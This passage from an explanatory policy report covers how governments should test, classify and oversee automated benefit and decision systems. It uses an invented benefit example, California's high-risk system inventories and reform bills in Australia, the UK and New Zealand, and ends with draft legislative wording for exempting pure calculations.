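The court left the choice of remedy to the government. According to the UK Parliament's *Parliamentary Debate*, the government then said that many people with two wages in one period would not lose money, because their next award would rise to compensate. This can be true for claimants without a work allowance, because DWP deducts the same percentage from all their earnings, but it isn't true for single parents like Johnson.

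### Checking the code against the law

How much testing a calculation needs depends on how many people it affects and how much they could lose. A tool that turns a date of birth into an age may need only a dozen test dates. A program that sets a monthly benefit needs more thorough tests, which the department should repeat whenever the law or the code changes.

A good place to start is the list of steps and provisions that the department made when it classified the system. It can add test cases close to the point where each answer changes. Part of the resulting table for the invented benefit might look like this:

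| Provision | Rule in the code | Test case | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claimant must be 18 or over | Refuse anyone under 18 | 18th birthday is tomorrow | Refuse |
| The first 1,000 of income doesn't count | No reduction up to 1,000 | Income of 1,000, then 1,001 | 600, then 599.60 |
| The award falls by 40% of the rest | Subtract 40% of income above 1,000 | Income of 2,499 | 0.40 |
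| Nothing is payable once the reduction reaches 600 | Replace a negative award with zero | Income of 3,000 | 0, not −200 |
| None found | Ask claimants with children for a signed consent | Claimant with a child and no consent form | Find a provision or delete the rule |
| The department may accept a late claim for good reason | None found | Claim 12 days late, with a hospital letter | Refer to an official |

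As the last two rows show, the table can reveal both conditions that programmers have added, such as the consent that BOSCO allegedly required from large families, and provisions that they have left out.

A second person should then independently recalculate some real awards from the legislation. If they work from the specification, they will repeat any mistake it contains. A lawyer should check their reading of the legislation, because most teams in the bankruptcy experiment misread even the clear part of the statute.

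If 300 randomly chosen awards are all correct, the overall error rate is probably below 1%. But a random sample can miss a small group entirely. If one claimant in 200 is a widow, a sample of 300 has about a 22% chance of containing no widows. The tester should therefore add cases for every row of the table.

Real records are useful for testing because invented data tends to leave out irregularities. One DWP official who gave evidence in Johnson assumed that employers who paid wages early would still report the normal payday. The tax authority had told employers to do this in its guidance, and if the claimants' employers had followed it, some of the double payments would never have appeared. A few months of actual payroll reports would have revealed the problem that test data based on the guidance would have missed.

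### Looking for results that make no sense

Code can pass all these tests and still produce an unlawful result, so the department also needs a test that doesn't assume the regulations give the right answer. For example, it could take a claimant, change a fact that shouldn't matter, and compare the totals for a whole year with and without the change.

For example, a claimant of the invented benefit who earns 1,500 a month and claims on the 15th receives 400 every month, or 4,800 a year. The tester changes only the claim date, to the 31st. If two wages then count towards the same monthly award four times in the year, the total falls to 4,000. Checking each month separately would not reveal this loss, because every award follows the formula.

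The tester should then ask whether any purpose of the law explains the difference. If none does, the department's lawyers and the people who write the regulations need to know, because programmers can't lawfully correct it on their own. Most odd results won't be irrational in the legal sense, but a large, predictable loss that serves no purpose deserves attention even if a court might allow it.

### Letting people find and correct errors

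The department should publish its rules in plain language, with the date of each version and enough worked examples for a claimant or adviser to reproduce an award. It can check whether this is enough by giving an outside adviser five anonymised cases and comparing the adviser's answers with its own. The Ombudsman doubted whether Australia's publication of its aged care algorithm would let outsiders reproduce its results. Publishing the rules should give fraudsters little help, because the criteria for a true calculation are already in public law.

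Each result should also show the facts behind it. A claimant can learn very little from "Award: 0", but if the result also shows "Income 3,000, from wages received on 28 February and 29 March", they can see at once that the program has counted two months' pay.

When someone reports a mistake, staff should log the mistake, its cause, how many other people it could affect, and when the department corrected the code and paid any arrears. They should search all the records for the same pattern, because few of the people affected will complain. After the Johnson ruling, the government told the UK Parliament that it knew of about 1,000 affected claimants who had disputed their earnings, just over 1% of the 85,000 who may have had the problem.

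Claimants shouldn't have to wait for new software before they get the right payment. An official needs the power to correct an individual result by hand and to stop the program from reversing the correction the following month. A solicitor for the claimants told the court that DWP already had a similar workaround for people whose apparent lack of wages would otherwise have brought them under the limit on total benefits. If the regulation itself causes the problem, an official may have no power to pay more, so the department also needs a way to send these cases to the minister who can amend the regulation.

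## Writing the exclusion and keeping classifications current

How legislators draft the oversight rule determines whether a department must test and explain a system or only ought to. They can exclude calculations, cover only AI, cover every automated decision system, or cover every system and impose stricter duties on those with greater impact.

Suppose a government has 200 systems. Of these, 150 only calculate, 30 apply judgement through hand-written rules, and 20 use learned models. Sixty have a high impact on people: 20 of the calculations, 25 of the hand-written systems and 15 of the learned models. A full impact assessment takes 20 staff days, a short register entry takes one, and working out whether a rule covers a system takes half a day. (All these figures are invented.)

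| Design | Full assessments | Staff days | Judgement systems without a full assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclude calculations | 50 | 1,100 | None, if departments classify correctly |
| Cover only AI | 20 | 500 | 30 |
| Cover every system | 200 | 4,000 | None |
| Cover every system, with duties that rise with impact | 60 | 1,400 | 10, all low-impact |

Excluding calculations focuses the work on systems whose answers people can't check against the law. But departments can mislabel judgement systems as calculations. If they mislabel one in five of their 50 judgement systems, ten will be exempt from every duty, and outsiders may never learn that those ten exist.

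An AI-only rule takes little effort to apply and focuses on the systems that staff are least able to explain, but it misses simpler automated systems. In *Fairer and Faster Government Decisions* (2026), Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, criticises the Australian government's current AI policy for this omission. She points out that most automated decisions don't use AI and gives Robodebt and the aged care tool as examples. Robodebt is the better example, because the aged care tool's regression equations might count as AI under some definitions.

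Covering every system avoids arguments about the boundary but could overload departments. CalMatters (2025) reports that three legislative analyses put the cost of a Californian proposal at hundreds of millions of dollars a year. That proposal required risk assessments only for algorithms that could make "consequential" decisions, so a rule without that limit would presumably cost more. Departments with thousands of forms to fill in would probably start copying old answers.

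If duties increase with a system's impact, a simple program that sets millions of pensions gets more attention than a learned model that sorts office mail. But departments then have a reason to understate the impact. A fraud team could rate the profile it uses to choose whom to check as low-impact, on the grounds that nobody loses a benefit merely by being checked.

Canada combines the designs by excluding calculations and then setting duties by impact level. A better combination would also require departments to list the calculations they exclude, so that outsiders could find a points table mislabelled as a calculation. In the example, 200 register entries and 50 full assessments would take 1,200 days, only 100 more than a plain exclusion.

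### How well agencies classify themselves

A 2023 California law requires the state's technology department to publish an annual inventory of high-risk automated decision systems. To meet the definition, a system must derive from machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI, and must produce a simple output such as a score. It must also assist or replace a discretionary human decision that has a legal or similarly significant effect. The law expressly excludes calculators and databases.

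For its first inventory, the California Department of Technology emailed 204 agencies and received 198 replies. No agency reported a high-risk system, according to the department's *High-Risk Automated Decision System* (2025). The agencies had to interpret the law largely by themselves. The department's *Frequently Asked Questions* refers anyone who needs help with this to their own lawyers, and all three of its worked examples use AI or a statistical model.

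KPBS's *California admits using high-risk AI* (2026) explains why the result surprised critics. The prisons department had used COMPAS, a tool that assesses prisoners, for at least a decade. The employment department had used a fraud detection system that paused benefits for 600,000 people over the 2020 Christmas holidays.

The second inventory, published in June 2026, includes COMPAS and a fraud detection tool at the employment department. The California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory* (2026) reports that 175 of 182 agencies completed the survey and the other seven received exceptions. Four agencies reported eight systems: six in use, one in development and one abandoned trial. Six other agencies reported seven systems and then withdrew them.

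According to KPBS, the technology department attributed the longer list in the second inventory to a more thorough review of the responses, including meetings with agencies. However, the inventory describes interviews only with agencies that had reported a system. The department can use such interviews to remove systems reported by mistake, but not to find systems that agencies left out. It could also interview 20 randomly chosen agencies that reported no systems, and ask each for a list of programs that affect payments, penalties or investigations.

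Most of the withdrawals look right, including those of two traffic research tools, a cybersecurity product and a camera system with its automated features switched off. The health funding portal is less clear. The agency's reasons included that the portal materially affects no individual, and that it uses no AI, statistics or analytics "in determining eligibility". That wording does not rule out the use of hand-written rules to determine eligibility. Under a rule like Canada's, someone would need to check whether any such rules came from legislation.

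The inventory does include some tools that use simple arithmetic. One parole tool combines scores for factors such as housing, employment and compliance with conditions, and recommends either keeping a person on parole or discharging them. The prisons department reported the tool as high-risk even though a clerk could do the sum.

The cost estimates also suggest that the inventory is incomplete. If assessments cost $200 million a year and the state had only six systems in use, assessing each one would cost over $33 million a year. Either the analysts greatly overestimated the cost or they expected many more systems, though the proposal they analyzed did not use exactly the same definition as the inventory.

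A broader definition produces a very different count. The New South Wales Ombudsman's 2024 survey of state agencies and local councils included simple rule-based systems and identified 275 systems in use or planned. New Zealand's 2018 review of government algorithms separated "business rules", fairly simple rules written by people, from the algorithms it examined. A hand-written fraud profile could therefore appear in the first count but not the second, and neither count shows which government automates more judgement.

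Outside groups can find systems that governments don't declare. Public Law Project's *Public law litigation in the automated state* reports that the charity's register had recorded 55 tools used in UK administrative decisions as of 2025. That count is a minimum because the register depends on what outsiders can discover.

### Reform proposals

On 7 September 2026 Chaney introduced a private member's bill in Australia. The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* reports that the bill would carry out the Robodebt Royal Commission's recommendations for a legal framework and an independent monitor. Chaney's policy paper, on which the bill is based, defines automated decision-making as any decision that an automated process makes or materially influences. The definition expressly includes rule-based systems, even one that calculates and pays a rebate after a doctor's visit.

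The bill covers "significant" automated administrative action, according to a machine-written summary in OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), a page on a site that tracks parliament. Agencies would have to assess risks and explain automated decisions, and humans would need the power to override high-risk systems. The bill would also prohibit automating discretionary judgements, with some exceptions. An agency would therefore still have to separate calculation from judgement to find out whether it could automate a step.

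Another Australian bill draws a similar line for the opposite purpose. It would let computers make "evaluative determinations" under the National Disability Insurance Scheme, which funds support for disabled people. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reports that this term covers exercising a discretion, making an evaluative judgement and forming a state of mind. A drafter could use the same definition to specify what an exclusion for calculations must not cover.

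Kate Chaney's *Push for path to appeal computer-determined health care* (2026) reports that the government is unlikely to support her bill because the government is developing its own framework. In July 2026 the government gave that task to the Attorney-General as one of five AI safety priorities. It has not published a definition of the framework's scope. The Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025), a summary of 41 submissions and other consultation responses, records a view that exemptions should be exceptional. The examples it gives are national security, law enforcement and protecting people from harm, and it does not mention calculations. If the framework followed that view literally, it would cover the age check.

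In England and Wales, the Law Commission's *Fourteenth Programme of Law Reform* (2025) includes a project on decisions made by or for public bodies "using algorithmic processes and artificial intelligence", with varying degrees of human involvement. This description doesn't exclude calculations. The project will begin by identifying significant systems across government and the legal barriers they face. The Commission may then recommend a general legal framework, separate reforms for particular departments, or a guide to good practice. A guide could define the boundary less precisely than a statute, because a department would not break the law by misreading the guide.

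New Zealand's government has also asked the Law Commission, its law reform body, to review government use of automated decision-making. The Commission expected to begin around the middle of 2026. *Law Commission to review automated decision-making by government* (2026) defines the subject as the use of digital technologies, including AI, "to assist decision-making processes". Taken literally, this definition covers spreadsheets and perhaps word processors. That breadth is reasonable for a review meant to find problems, but a law with the same wording would need an exclusion or different levels of duty.

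### A classification record

A classification record lets someone outside the department check the reasoning. For each step, it should give the legal source, who chose the criterion, how the program gets the facts, the effect of a wrong answer, who can correct it, and what would reopen the classification.

The tables below show the completed record for the invented benefit, assuming that the program sends late claims to an official, decides steps 1 and 4 to 8 itself, and refers suspicious claims to an investigator.

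| Step | Legal source | Who chose the criterion | How the facts are found | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Did the claim arrive in time? | Claim period | Legislature | Department's record of arrival | Calculation |
| 2. Was there a good reason for lateness? | "For good reason" | Legislature, but an official must weigh the reason | Official reads the claimant's evidence | Judgement by an official |
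| 3. Will the department accept the late claim? | "May accept" | Legislature leaves the choice to an official | Official's finding at step 2 | Discretion used by an official |
| 4. Is the claimant 18 or over? | Age limit, with no date for the test | Legislature chose 18; programmer chose the date | Registered date of birth | Judgement until regulations set the date |
| 5. Do two records belong to the same person? | None | Supplier | Names and addresses in two databases | Judgement |
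| 6. Is the claimant living as a couple? | Household condition | Programmer chose six months at one address | Address record, as a proxy | Judgement |
| 7. What is the monthly income? | Income rule | Legislature; programmer chose how to convert weekly pay | Unconfirmed payroll file | Judgement until the department fixes both problems |
| 8. How much is the award? | Formula | Legislature | Income from step 7 | Calculation |
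| 9. Should staff check for fraud? | General power to investigate | Fraud team | Bank, address and employment records | Judgement |

| Step | Effect of a wrong answer | Who can correct it | Reopen if |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A claimant who applied in time has to give a reason for lateness | Claims officer | The program starts refusing late claims |
| 2 | The claimant may lose up to 600 a month | Review officer | Software starts summarising or ranking reasons |
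| 3 | The claimant may lose up to 600 a month | Review officer | The department codes its policy on late claims |
| 4 | The first payment may change by up to 600 | Claims officer | Regulations set the date |
| 5 | Another person's household may count against the claimant | Claims officer who can see both records | The supplier changes the matching rules or adds a database |
| 6 | The claimant loses the whole award | Claims officer who can see the household evidence | The law defines a couple, or staff change the six months |
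| 7 | Counting 400 in travel expenses cuts an award from 400 to 240 | Claims officer who can see the payslip | Employers change what they report |
| 8 | Everyone with the same income gets the wrong amount | Payments manager | The legislature changes the formula |
| 9 | An honest claimant faces an investigation | Investigator for the case; fraud manager for the points | Staff change the points, the cut-off or the group of claimants |

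The record should name a post with the power to change the result, not just "staff". For example, one tool in the Californian inventory scores prisoners from 1 to 5 for the risk of reoffending, and a score of 5 excludes them from some community programmes. The prisons department can't change an automated score, so anyone who disputes one must appeal to the county that reported their criminal history. The county may be able to correct a wrongly recorded conviction, but nothing in the inventory suggests that it can change the weight the tool gives to a correctly recorded one.

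For decision support, the department should also keep evidence of what the reviewer does. The UK Parliament's *Public Authority Algorithmic and Automated Decision-Making Systems Bill* would have required authorities to log whether each final decision followed the system's recommendation, and normally to keep the logs for at least five years. An auditor could use such logs to check whether a reviewer has ever disagreed with the system.

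### When to reopen a classification

The Government of Canada's scope guide treats an existing system as new if a change to its scope or functionality could affect the decision. Such changes include upgrading its analytical capabilities or giving it to another department for a different service, but not moving the same system to a cloud server. If a system built after April 2020 changes significantly, the department must update the impact assessment and may also need new legal advice and privacy documents.

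This is a good starting point, but it covers only changes to the system, and a classification can become wrong even if the system stays the same. If the legislature let the department choose which other payments count as income, step 7 would require judgement, although the code would be the same. Employers might also start including travel expenses in payroll reports, or officials who used to read each file might start approving every recommendation.

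Several small changes can also add up to a significant one. If the fraud team lowers its cut-off from 5 points to 4, and a year later to 3, each change may look like routine maintenance. Together they allow a change of bank account, worth 3 points, to trigger an investigation by itself. Reviewers should therefore compare the current version with the one the department last classified, not with the previous release.

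The simplest safeguard is to add a question to the form staff use to approve software changes, asking whether the change affects any entry in the record. The lawyers who track new legislation and the managers who arrange data feeds should answer the same question. A review every two years would catch some of what they miss, including changes in how officials use the output.

### Draft wording for the exclusion

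A legislator could adapt this wording:

> These rules apply to any computer system that takes, or helps an official take, a step in an administrative decision, including a decision to check or investigate a person. A step is exempt from every duty except publication of its classification record if it meets all of these conditions. (1) Legislation sets the criterion, every figure in it and what follows from the result. (2) Applying the criterion does not involve weighing evidence, choosing between lawful outcomes or estimating anything about a person. (3) The facts are the ones that legislation names, and they come from a record that settles them, an official who has confirmed them, or an earlier step with its own classification record. (4) The program adds no choice that could change whether someone qualifies, faces a penalty or undergoes a check, or that could, together with its other choices,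 change what someone receives by more than a trivial amount. (5) The agency can test the step separately and has published an up-to-date classification record for it. "Legislation" includes regulations but not an agency's manuals or policies.

The table applies this wording to the invented benefit, assuming that the department has published the record and can test each step separately.

| Step | Condition it fails | Result |
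|---|---|---|
| 1. Claim in time | None | Exempt |
| 2. Good reason | Not applicable, because no computer takes or assists the step | Outside the rules |
| 3. Accepting a late claim | Not applicable, for the same reason | Outside the rules |
| 4. Age | 4, because the programmer chose the date | Covered until regulations set the date |
| 5. Record match | 1 and 2 | Covered |
| 6. Couple | 1 to 4 | Covered |
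| 7. Income | 3 and 4 | Covered until an official confirms the figure and regulations settle how to convert weekly pay |
| 8. Award | None | Exempt |
| 9. Fraud check | 1, 2 and 4 | Covered |

Step 1 is exempt only because the program sends late claims to an official. If the program refused them, the step would fail condition 1, because the legislation allows the department to accept a late claim. If software began to recommend answers at steps 2 and 3, those steps would fail condition 2.

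If condition 3 did not refer to an earlier step, the award formula would lose its exemption because of the unconfirmed payroll figure, and reviewers would have to assess the formula for a problem that arises at step 7. The wording keeps step 7 covered, so the department still has to deal with the payroll figure.

Because condition 2 bans estimates, a tool like Australia's aged care algorithm remains subject to the rules even if legislation sets every weight. A department might worry that its benefit formula also counts as an estimate of what people need to live on, so the legislator should explain in a note that a formula defining an entitlement is not an estimate.

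The wording is too strict in at least one case. A department that picks 500 claims at random for checking would fail condition 1, because no legislation sets the number 500. An impact assessment would add little there, so the legislator could also exempt random selection, provided the agency publishes the sample size and which claims were eligible.
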